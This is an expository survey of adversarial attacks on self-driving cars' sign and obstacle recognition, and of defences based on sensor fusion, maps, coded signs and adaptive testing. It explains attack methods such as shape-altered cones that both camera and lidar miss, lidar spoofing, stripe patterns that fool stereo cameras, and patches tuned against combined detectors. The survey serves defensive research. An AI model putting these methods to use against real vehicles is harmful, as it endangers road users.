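At 50 metres, this lidar can barely distinguish an octagon from a square. At 25 metres it probably can, but the strokes of the letters are still narrower than the gaps between the points. Distinguishing an octagon from a circle requires a distance of roughly 10 to 20 metres, because the two outlines differ by only about 3 centimetres at the middle of each side. The lidar check is therefore more useful in the United States, where speed limit signs are rectangular, than in Europe, where they are round. Software can combine several sweeps as the car approaches to fill some of the gaps, but very bright reflections can spill into neighbouring measurements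 and make the sign look larger than it is.

Radar adds little to sign recognition. At 50 metres, a radar with an angular resolution of one degree can't distinguish details smaller than 87 centimetres, which is more than the width of the sign. Paint has practically no effect on radio waves. A flat plate reflects them like a mirror, so a sign at an angle to the car may return hardly any signal. Radar can sometimes confirm that a metal object stands at the roadside, but that object could be a lamp post.

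### A camera that reads "45" and a lidar that finds an octagon

*Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (Barncard, 2020) reports an example of how such a check might work, given by Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The camera network mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, as in the RP2 attack. The lidar detects an octagon, which is the wrong shape for a speed limit sign, and satellite positioning places the car at the junction of two major roads, where a stop sign is more likely. Jha offered this as an illustration when the American defence research agency DARPA awarded his team 2.7 million dollars to work on such defences. The team included Atul Prakash, one of the researchers who had devised the sticker attacks.

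Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that stickers barely affect lidar measurements because they change an object's texture but not its shape.

The lidar outline can correct the classifier's answer only if it is reliable enough. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the misled classifier reduces the odds of a stop sign to 1 to 50. If the lidar's octagon has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the location a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 38 to 50, or a probability of 43 per cent. A speed limit sign would still be slightly more likely, though the disagreement could trigger a warning. If the octagon's ratio were 99, the probability of a stop sign would be 80 per cent. The location's ratio is low because many large junctions have traffic lights instead of stop signs, and a speed limit sign may stand just beyond a junction.

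A stop sign is also the easiest case for this method. If an attacker changes a speed limit sign from 35 to 85, the lidar still detects the same upright rectangle.

### Maps and roadworks

Unlike lidar, a map can supply the speed limit. But it can be out of date where roads have changed, most often at roadworks, where a temporary sign may set a limit of 60 on a road that the map lists at 100.

Suppose the map gives a limit of 100, but the camera correctly reads "60", and its reading favours 60 over 100 by a factor of 99. If the software assumes that the map is right 97 per cent of the time, the probability of a 60 limit is about 75 per cent. If it assumes 99.9 per cent, the probability drops to 9 per cent and the car ignores a genuine sign. Either figure could be accurate on average across a country and still be wrong at roadworks. A system that recognises cones and barriers could give the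 map less weight there. If it treated 60 and 100 as equally likely before reading the sign, the probability of a 60 limit would be 99 per cent.

An attacker can exploit this solution. Forged limits and genuine temporary limits differ from the map in the same way, so placing a few cones beside a false sign makes it more credible. Maps are more useful when an attacker hides a sign. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera cannot find, the car can slow down, which does little harm even if the road authority has removed the sign.

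The car needs to know its position to find the right entry on the map. An error of a few metres can make it look up a service road instead of the motorway beside it, which has a different limit. Attackers can also transmit false satellite signals. This attack has long been studied, and Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri write in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the industry has relatively mature countermeasures.

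The map may not be independent of the camera. Some companies, including Mobileye, build maps from what the cameras in customers' cars record. If the same network misreads an altered sign in every passing car, the error can end up in the map, which then appears to confirm the misreading. Using the road authority's records would avoid this, as long as someone updates them when a new sign goes up.

### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

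In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, the supplier whose older device ignored the colour of signs, published an argument for using several sensing systems. They wanted dangerous perception errors, such as missing a car or seeing one that is not there, to be as rare as one in a billion. Testing a single system to that standard would take about a billion examples. They therefore proposed three systems and a majority vote, with a condition weaker than full independence:

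P(systems 1 and 2 both fail) ≤ c · p₁ · p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and c limits how much more often the systems may fail together than they would if they were independent. If the condition holds for every pair and each system fails with probability at most p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp². For p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 3, this is 0.9 in a billion. Engineers could then test each system separately on about 100,000 examples.

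It is hard to show that c is small, because a test on 100,000 examples would almost certainly contain no joint failure even if c were 1,000 times as large. The value of c has to come from either an argument about how the sensors work or a test as long as the one the method was meant to avoid. Mobileye argued from physics that, for example, bad weather makes a camera miss objects, while reflections from particles in the air are more likely to make a lidar detect objects that do not exist.

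Mobileye later used the name True Redundancy for a design with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the car's surroundings, and if their failures are independent, the rate at which both fail is the product of their separate failure rates. The argument is strong for obstacles, because lidar and radar can detect a lorry without a camera. It is much weaker for signs, because the radar and lidar subsystem gets almost no information from them. The table uses invented failure rates and assumes independence throughout.

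| Task | Camera fails | Radar and lidar fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a lorry ahead | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Recognise a stop sign | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5, using the outline | 1 in 50,000 |
| Read the number on a speed limit sign | 1 in 10,000 | Always | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second subsystem contributes nothing, and a published reliability figure for obstacles would not apply. A second reading of the number has to come from another camera, a map or a message from the sign itself. Many cars also lack the second subsystem. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe an industry-wide move towards relying mainly or entirely on cameras, with Tesla deliberately leaving out lidar and radar.

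### An object that camera and lidar both missed

Fusion is a plausible defence as long as an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues used obstacles to test whether an attacker could. Stickers mislead cameras but not lidar, and researchers had used laser pulses only against lidar, so an attacker combining the two would have had to synchronise them. The group looked for a single object that would mislead both sensors, and chose to alter its shape because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points.

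Their method, MSF-ADV, starts from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves the corners of its surface mesh. A program simulates how the altered object would appear in camera and lidar data, and computes gradients that show which movements make it harder to detect. Many lidar systems sort points into cells, which blocks this calculation because a small movement usually leaves a point in the same cell and has no measurable effect. Cao and colleagues replaced this sorting step with a smooth approximation. The finished object can pass for a slightly worn or broken cone.

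The attack was white-box, against the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, 100 recorded driving scenes for each | More than 91% success |
| Objects designed for one fusion method, tried on another | About 75% success on average |
| 3D-printed object in front of a vehicle's lidar | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
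| Miniature set-up with camera and lidar, 20 positions | Both missed it in 85–90% of cases |
| Apollo in a driving simulator, altered cone | 100 collisions in 100 runs |
| Apollo in a driving simulator, normal cone | No collisions |

The physical evidence that camera and lidar fail together is more limited than the simulated evidence. The test with a full-size vehicle used only the lidar, and the miniature test covered 20 positions. Still, one altered shape defeated both sensors, so their failures under attack are not independent.

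A similar attack on a sign would have to change the plate. Someone could bolt a flat board behind a stop sign so that both the camera and the lidar detect a rectangular outline. The board would be conspicuous, and the word "STOP" would still be legible, but a system that relied on matching shape readings from the two sensors would accept the wrong shape.

### When one misled sensor is enough

Cao and colleagues observe that if one sensor is unaffected, some fusion method could always use it to correct the result. That method would have to identify the unaffected sensor, and actual systems may not do so. In 2024, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues reported that printed patches, which changed the camera image but not the lidar measurements, compromised all six camera–lidar fusion models they tested. One model's detection score for a target object fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

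Many of these models merge the internal features of the two sensors' networks before detecting anything. Training sets how much the merged network relies on each feature, using ordinary scenes in which both sensors work, so a corrupted camera feature can outweigh a correct lidar feature. Fixed rules that compare the two networks' final outputs are easier to inspect, and engineers can add a safety rule, such as requiring the car to slow down whenever the lidar detects an octagon and the camera detects a speed limit sign.

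An attacker can fire laser pulses that the lidar mistakes for reflections from an object. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that combining camera and lidar data helps against crude versions of this attack, because the software can discard false points that match nothing in the camera image.

The frustum attack avoids the mismatch. A camera measures an object's direction but not, by itself, its distance, so an object boxed in the image could be anywhere in a widening region of space called the frustum. The attacker places the false points in the frustum of a real car. The camera then confirms that a car is in that direction, while the lidar gives the wrong distance to it. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack worked on six perception designs, some using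 lidar alone and others using both sensors, and evaded three defences against false lidar points.

Someone who forges a traffic sign can make the camera and lidar data agree without extra effort. If the attacker pastes a printed 80 over the 30 on a real sign, the camera reads 80 and the lidar correctly detects a plate of the right size at the roadside, so the data from both sensors are consistent with the false limit.

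Attackers can also combine two methods. The review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026) argues that attackers exploit the redundancy of fused sensors. It simulates a proof-of-concept attack that uses infrared light against the camera and false points against the lidar, but does not test it on a real car.

Attackers can also fool lidar without electronics. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to add objects to a lidar's measurements or erase them. A mirror deflects the pulse, so the lidar may receive no reflection from the real surface, or receive one from somewhere else and plot it in the wrong place. Adding radar does not necessarily protect the system. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a study in which two small objects continuously hid a vehicle from a system using lidar, camera and radar, in tests with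 a real automated car.

### Tape on the sensors and software inside them

An attacker can alter the sensor instead of the scene. *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, by Marco Calipari and colleagues in Munich, describes such an attack on lidars and cameras. It received a best paper award at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, according to *M.Sc. Marco Calipari*, his page at the Technical University of Munich. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker places a particular kind of tape over the sensor. This requires physical access to the car, but both sensors are on the outside and few owners inspect them.

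An attack method that works on either the camera or the lidar is not quite a common-cause failure, because the attacker may still need to alter each sensor separately. But someone who can reach the camera behind its pane can probably reach the lidar too, so it would be unwise to multiply the two probabilities as if the attacks were independent. An altered sensor also stays altered at every sign the car passes, whereas a sticker affects only one sign.

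Malicious software could affect both sensors without any visible change. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studies attackers who alter camera or lidar data from inside the system, with only partial information and while keeping the data format valid. Sensors from one supplier, or on one computer network, could share this weakness. They may also share a clock. If an attacker shifts the time stamps by half a second, a car at 50 km/h combines a camera image with lidar points measured about 7 metres earlier on its route, even though each measurement is genuine.

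### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Two cameras side by side can estimate distance without a lidar. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

Z = f · B / d

A repeating pattern makes the matching ambiguous, because each repeat looks like the next. With two cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, or about every 6 centimetres, shifts of 4.4 and 12.4 pixels match almost equally well, which would put the object at 19.1 or 6.8 metres.

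In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. They trace the weakness to how the cameras sample the image in pixels and how the software aligns the two pictures. They tested the attack on two conventional matching methods, three neural networks, two commercial stereo cameras and a model that fuses stereo images with lidar. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, it made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

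University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a road test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. Existing defences did not stop it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses the matching scores to detect and suppress suspicious distances.

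Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, stresses that the problem can arise without an attacker, for example at a fence with evenly spaced bars. Striped barriers at roadworks could plausibly cause it too, and they often stand beside the temporary signs that maps don't show.

The experiments concern obstacles, but a car can also use distance to check a sign's physical size or match the sign to an entry on the map. In the example above, software that placed a 75-centimetre sign at 19.1 metres would calculate its width as 143 centimetres. A size check based on stereo could therefore reject a genuine sign or, with another pattern, accept a false one.

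### Signs that carry a code

Road authorities could make signs easier for machines to read instead of adding sensors to cars. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) treats the sign as a transmitter and the car as a receiver. The sign carries a code visible only in infrared, with extra symbols that let software recover the message even if part of the code is dirty or damaged.

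A code with n symbols, of which k carry the message, has a minimum distance d, the smallest number of symbols in which two valid codes differ. The best codes reach d = n − k + 1. The software can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. With 15 symbols, 3 of them for the message, and 16 possible values per symbol, a sign could carry any of 4,096 messages. The best such code has a minimum distance of 13, so the software can correct six errors. If each symbol independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, seven or more errors occur in about 3.5 readings per million.

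Sayin and colleagues assume this independence for natural errors. It is questionable for signs, because a branch or a patch of snow covers neighbouring symbols together. An attacker is a greater problem, because people cannot see the code and the attacker therefore need not keep the changes small. An attacker who changes 7 of the 13 symbols that distinguish "stop" from another message produces a code that is closer to the other message, and the software "corrects" it to the wrong sign.

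That result still contains six apparent errors, which is suspicious. The proposed detector therefore raises an alarm with a probability that depends on the number of errors, so that an attacker cannot find a number that is certain to pass. The probabilities come from a game in which the attacker knows the detector's rule and chooses the most damaging response. The calculation accounts for missed attacks, wrong readings, false alarms and the number of symbols the attacker has to change.

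However, counting errors cannot reveal a forgery if the attacker changes all 13 symbols or sticks a complete code over the old one, because the new code contains no errors. Preventing this requires a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a public key. The road authority's signature would cover the sign's meaning, position, direction and expiry date. Without the position, an attacker could copy a valid code from one road to another.

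A common type of signature takes 512 bits, which makes the code harder to read from a distance. A grid of 30 by 30 cells could hold the signature, a short message and some error correction. If it needs two pixels per cell, the camera from the earlier example (1,920 pixels across 50 degrees) could read this grid on a 75-centimetre sign from about 26 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in less than two seconds. The infrared filter that Kühr's group proposed against infrared attacks would also block the code, so the car would need a second camera without one.

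Radio avoids the problem of distance. Sayin and colleagues mention short-range transmitters as an alternative, but note that attackers can interfere with those too. Attackers can still jam a signed message, even though the signature lets a receiver detect forgeries.

Road authorities would have to install and maintain the codes or transmitters, and carmakers would have to fit the receivers. Somebody would also have to issue keys to thousands of national and local authorities and cancel stolen ones. A stolen key would compromise every sign in its area at once. During the changeover, cars would still have to obey signs without a code, so an attacker could cover the code and attack the camera as before.

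### Signs redesigned for neural networks

A new printed design needs no receiver or key. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, searched for drawings and colours that make signs harder to attack. They describe the task as

minimise over designs S and networks F: average of [ maximum over attacks δ of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful attack on a sign x with true class y, as in adversarial training. The outer part then adjusts the sign's design as well as the network. The sign's shape stays fixed because it has its own meaning; for example, a triangle indicates a warning.

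The program first chooses a drawing for each type of sign by training a network on attacked images for each candidate and keeping the drawing with the highest robust accuracy. It then adjusts the drawing's colours in small steps, using the fast gradient sign method in reverse to reduce the loss on attacked images.

Shua and colleagues tested their sign designs against two kinds of white-box attack: small changes to all pixels and an inconspicuous patch covering about 5 per cent of the image. Combined with adversarial training, the designs raised robust accuracy by up to 25.18 per cent over the best existing methods, and also improved accuracy on clean images. In a user study, people recognised the signs designed against one kind of attack as well as standard signs, but recognised those designed against the other slightly less well.

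The experiment covered seven types of sign and used synthetic images, produced with the method that Maletzky's group had developed for comparing Austrian and German pictograms. The designs for resisting the two kinds of attack also differ, but a country can put up only one version of each sign. The patch attack is more relevant to real roads, since an attacker with stickers cannot make small changes to every pixel.

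Standards bodies, such as FHWA in the United States, would have to adopt the new design, and local authorities would replace the signs over many years. Networks would meanwhile have to recognise both versions, and Maletzky's results show how much accuracy can drop on an unfamiliar one. The new design would not prove that a sign is genuine, because a forger could print it as easily as the old one.

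## Attackers who know how the cues are combined

Most of the attacks on signs described so far targeted a single network, whereas an adaptive attack targets the complete defended system, including its fusion rule. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker starts after the defender has fully specified the defence, and is limited only by the agreed rules on what an attacker may know and change.

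### Why independence under noise is not enough

Of the changes an attacker could make to a given sign, some make component 1 fail, some make component 2 fail, and some may make both fail. A noise test estimates how often a random change makes both fail. An attacker can search for such a change and needs to find only one.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose random disturbances defeat each component 1 per cent of the time and both together once in a million. Independent components would fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. But if an attacker finds one of the rare changes that defeat both components, they will fail together whenever that change is present.

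Testing with attacks on one component also cannot rule out a weakness shared by both. Such a test takes changes that defeat component 1 and checks how many also defeat component 2. If few do, a search aimed at component 1 rarely finds a shared weakness by accident, but a search aimed at both components might still find one.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three published detectors of adversarial examples and raised an alarm if any of the three did. Changes computed to evade one of the detectors evaded the other two in 21 and 18 per cent of cases, while changes computed to evade either of those two evaded the first in more than 90 per cent. The group then found changes that evaded all three at once. Misleading the network took a change of size 0.11 without the detectors and 0.18 with them, about 60 per cent more, measured as in the certificates for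 combined answers. People still could not see the larger change.

An attacker can also target cues jointly when they occupy separate parts of a sign. If the shape detector uses the rim and the text reader uses the middle, the attacker can design one patch for each, and neither patch disturbs the other. The effort needed to fool both cues is then only the sum of the efforts needed to fool each, whereas the probability that independent noise makes both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities.

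A low correlation between the components' errors, whether measured under noise or under attacks on one component, puts no limit on how often they fail together under a joint attack, though such an attack may not exist for every system. The theory of KEMLP, the system of weighted rules, has this gap because Gürel and colleagues assume that the components err independently among attacked signs. That assumption is false if the attacker deliberately damages two cues on the same sign.

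### What the defender still gains

Fusion can nevertheless make an attack more expensive. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the least effort that defeats each component separately. If the attacker has to defeat all of them, and the separate changes do not interfere with each other, then

largest of the cᵢ ≤ effort of the joint attack ≤ c₁ + c₂ + …

He et al. compared these efforts for two further defences. The first, feature squeezing, runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. The second combines a general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on some of the classes. The table shows the average size of the change for these two defences and the reported size for the three detectors.

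| Combined defence | Images | Comparison | Combined defence defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 3.86 (colour reduction alone) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.945 (colour reduction alone) | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 (undefended network) | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 (undefended network) | 0.18 |

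For the first two defences, the attack succeeded on every image tested. Against the specialists, it had to make 11 classifiers output the same wrong digit, yet the change needed was less than twice the size of that for one ordinary network. The second row looks odd because a change that defeats the whole defence should normally defeat its parts too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably did not find the smallest change that would work. All the figures are therefore upper limits on the effort an attacker needs.

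These experiments combined networks trained on the same images, or ran one network on several copies of an image. A sign's outline and its word have less in common, so combining them could help more. The best argument for fusion against a knowledgeable attacker is that an inconspicuous pattern would no longer be enough. On a real sign, the attacker might also have to attach a board to the octagon or cover some of the letters, which people would notice.

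The argument depends on each auxiliary detector failing only when a person would also struggle to recognise the cue. A small network trained to find octagons may have its own adversarial patterns, and one of these could defeat it while drivers can still see the octagon clearly. The argument also depends on someone noticing the attack. Drivers cannot see infrared light on the letters, and if a car has no driver, even conspicuous stickers may go unreported until a road crew passes.

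An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can cover the sign with a bin bag. Once misleading the cameras takes as much effort and attracts as much attention as covering the sign, adding visual cues gives no further protection against attacks that hide it. Only a source that does not depend on the sign's appearance, such as a map, can still help.

### Two failures are enough

The earlier invented example, in which stickers misled the main classifier, shows how few cues an attacker may need to defeat. The prior odds are even, and the likelihood ratios are 19 for a visible octagon, 4 for red, 30 for the word STOP and 1/50 for the misled classifier. A missing cue counts against a stop sign, with a likelihood ratio of 1/19 for the octagon, 1/4 for red and about 1/10 for the word (10 per cent divided by 97 per cent, or 0.103).

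| What the attacker defeats | Odds of a stop sign | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 19 × 4 × 30 ÷ 50 = 45.6 | 98% |
| Classifier and red | 19 × 1/4 × 30 ÷ 50 = 2.85 | 74% |
| Classifier and word | 19 × 4 × 0.103 ÷ 50 = 0.16 | 14% |
| Classifier and octagon | 1/19 × 4 × 30 ÷ 50 = 0.13 | 11% |

An attacker can therefore succeed by causing two well-chosen failures, even though two of the three cues still indicate a stop sign. Hiding the word is probably easiest. The attacker could cover the letters with the stickers that mislead the classifier, so that one set of stickers causes both failures.

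Hiding a cue removes its support, and its absence then counts as evidence against a stop sign. When the octagon disappears, its ratio changes from 19 to 1/19, which divides the odds by 361. Hiding the word divides them by 291 and hiding the red by only 16, so an attacker who knows these numbers will not target the colour.

A designer can reduce the penalty for a missing cue. Suppose the designer expects attackers to cover the word on so many signs that the reader misses it on half of all stop signs. The ratio for a missing word then rises from 0.103 to 50/97, or 0.52, and the probability of a stop sign in the third row rises from 14 to 44 per cent. Finding the word also becomes weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 17 instead of 30. If attacks are in fact rare, this protection makes the system less accurate on ordinary signs.

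### Requiring all cues, any cue or a majority

Simple voting rules make the attacker's task easier to count. If a system with n detectors answers "stop" whenever at least k of them find their cue, then

detectors to defeat in order to hide a sign = n − k + 1

detectors to mislead in order to forge a sign = k

The number of detectors an attacker must fool to hide a sign and the number needed to forge one always add up to n + 1, so any change of k that makes hiding harder makes forging easier by the same number of detectors. These counts do not measure effort, because the attacker picks the easiest cues. In the table, which uses invented effort values, hiding takes 5 for the octagon, 3 for red and 1 for the word, while forging takes 3 for the octagon and 1 each for red and the word.

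| Rule for answering "stop" | Cues to hide | Effort of hiding | Cues to forge | Effort of forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| At least two | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Any one | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The majority rule requires two failures in either direction, but it accepts a red rectangular board with "STOP" on it. Multiplying likelihood ratios has a similar weakness. If the classifier's answer "stop" has a likelihood ratio of 50, a white rectangular board that has "STOP" on it and misleads the classifier reaches odds of 50 × 30 ÷ (19 × 4), or 19.7, which is a 95 per cent probability of being a stop sign.

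The choice of rule also determines what the attacker has to optimise. We can give each detector a margin that is positive when it finds its cue. To hide a sign, the attacker has to make the smallest margin negative if the system requires all three cues, the middle one if it requires two, and the largest one if any cue is enough. In the same way, He and colleagues attacked their three detectors by searching for an image on which even the highest alarm score was too low to trigger an alarm.

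### When the cues disagree

When cues conflict, a system can respond without classifying the sign. It might show the driver no sign, prompt the driver to check, or slow the car as a precaution. An attacker may aim to trigger any of these responses, because making the cues disagree takes less work than changing the final classification.

Letting the system withhold an answer makes it harder for an attacker to forge a sign but easier to hide one. An attacker who wants to stop the car from reacting to a stop sign can do so with a blank display as well as with a wrong one. Asking the driver helps if the driver is watching the road. In the earlier camera example, the octagon and the letters became readable at about 30 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere may need longer to respond.

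Slowing down makes sense when the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. If p is the probability of a stop sign, M the harm of missing one and B the harm of slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down when

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a stop sign is 20 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down when the chance of a stop sign is above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. In the attack example, the car would then slow down even if the attacker had defeated both the classifier and the word cue, because the chance of a stop sign would still be 14 per cent. To prevent the car from slowing down, the attacker would have to defeat a third component.

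On ordinary roads, this caution sometimes slows cars for unaltered signs. With the error rates from the same example, the detectors mistakenly find at least two of the three stop-sign cues on 1.7 per cent of speed limit signs, which is enough to slow the car even when the classifier reads the sign correctly. If a million cars each passed 100 such signs a day, they would slow down needlessly 1.7 million times a day. If attackers had altered the sign on one pass in a million, the precaution would matter on at most 100 passes a day.

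Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, and it is an easier goal for an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic. A red octagon on an advertisement might slow every passing car without any attack on the main classifier. Gentle braking reduces the danger but has to start early. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a car needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 17 metres from 30 km/h. A car that starts to slow at the first weak hint that the cues conflict can still stop comfortably if closer images confirm a stop sign.

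Cars could also report disagreements to the road authority. Glare and motion blur vary from one passing car to the next, but a sticker or an overgrown branch affects all of them. If several cars report the same sign, a crew should probably inspect it, whether the cause is a sticker or a branch. The partly random alarm rule that Sayin and colleagues designed for infrared codes would suit these reports, since the next car may raise the alarm that the first one did not, but it would be harder to justify for braking.

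### How the defences were tested

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP against 46 attacks and disturbances, but 42 of these were versions of just 14 optimised disturbances, each computed on the main classifier, on a substitute for it and on a substitute for the whole system. The other four were the RP2 stickers and three ordinary disturbances. The stickers were the original ones, designed years earlier against a classifier alone. None of the 46 used the gradients of the octagon detector or any other auxiliary detector.

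The attack on a substitute for the whole system comes closest to an adaptive attack. The researchers trained the substitute, a single network, on the original training images with KEMLP's answers as labels. Those answers are nearly always correct on clean images, so the substitute could learn little about how KEMLP settles a disagreement. It also had the same design as the main classifier and was probably close to another copy of it. At size 8, KEMLP's accuracy was only about three points lower under this attack than under the one that imitated the main classifier alone, which fits this explanation. A substitute trained on attacked and partly covered signs would have had more disagreements to learn from.

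Gürel and colleagues explain that they could not attack the whole system directly because some of its parts have no usable gradient. GrabCut, for instance, separates the sign from its background by making a yes/no decision for each pixel. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) had already described a standard workaround, which runs the real component to get its output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against KEMLP, an attacker could keep GrabCut's outline fixed for a few steps, compute the gradients of the detectors that follow it, and then update the outline. It is unknown whether this would succeed, but the lack of usable gradients does not rule out an adaptive test.

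Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already undergone some form of adaptive testing. They substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of defences in every category they studied, including three that combined several networks. One of the three was Tianyu Pang's method of training networks to disagree on the less likely classes. Its accuracy on attacked images fell as the attack became more thorough:

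| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The permitted change was the same size throughout, so the original figure mostly reflected a weak search. Gao's group also used ten steps when testing voting among three networks for German signs, and the resulting robust accuracy may be too high for the same reason.

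Another of the three defences took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5 per cent. The average was not the ideal target, since misleading two of the three networks would have been enough. They conclude that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, and add that their results do not show the underlying techniques to be worthless.

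More recent work follows the same pattern. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was highly robust to AutoAttack, a widely used standard attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) built a stronger attack designed for it and concluded that the defence does not withstand worst-case changes well. *CARE* (2024), a study of computer security applications, also found that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple combinations of models. It reports better results for a combination with adversarial training and optimised weights, but these come from the developers' own tests.

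All these defences combine networks or filters, so they are imperfect evidence about a system that recognises signs by outline, colour and wording. Little attack research covers such systems. Pavlitska and colleagues list 19 studies of attacks on sign recognition, and the closest case is *DARTS*, in which the attackers printed patterns on round objects to get past the shape detector. This simple adaptive attack worked because they knew what the detector would accept.

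### A fair test of a combined system

A convincing test would start with a finished system, including its weights, thresholds and response to disagreement. The testers would then get full access and enough time to design attacks for it. They would have to fix the attacker's means in physical terms, for example stickers on up to a fifth of the sign's face but no changes to the plate. To hide a stop sign, they could search for a pattern δ that minimises

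size(δ) + c · average over views i of the log odds of "stop" for xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ)

As in RP2, Tᵢ fits the pattern to view i, and the constant c sets the weight of success relative to the pattern's size. The whole system produces the log odds, so the search can exploit any cue or combination of cues. To forge a sign, the testers would start from another object and raise the log odds instead.

The test should also meet these conditions:

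- The testers try the cheapest pairs of cues separately, because a search over the whole system can get stuck.
- They use smooth approximations for parts without gradients, and check the result with an attack that only queries the system.
- They increase the number of steps and attempts until accuracy stops falling. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack should always succeed; if it does not, the search is faulty.
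- They record which components failed on each attacked sign, so that joint failures are measured directly.
- They compare the system with the best single network, trained against attacks and tested with equal effort.
- They report errors and needless braking on ordinary signs alongside the results under attack.
- They print the most successful patterns, drive past them, and ask people whether they notice the alteration and can still read the sign.

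Measured robustness also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose one attack misleads the system on 40 of 100 signs and another on 30 different ones. If each attack is reported separately, the lowest robust accuracy is 60 per cent. An attacker who knows the system will choose whichever attack works on each sign, which reduces it to 30 per cent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting this lower figure.
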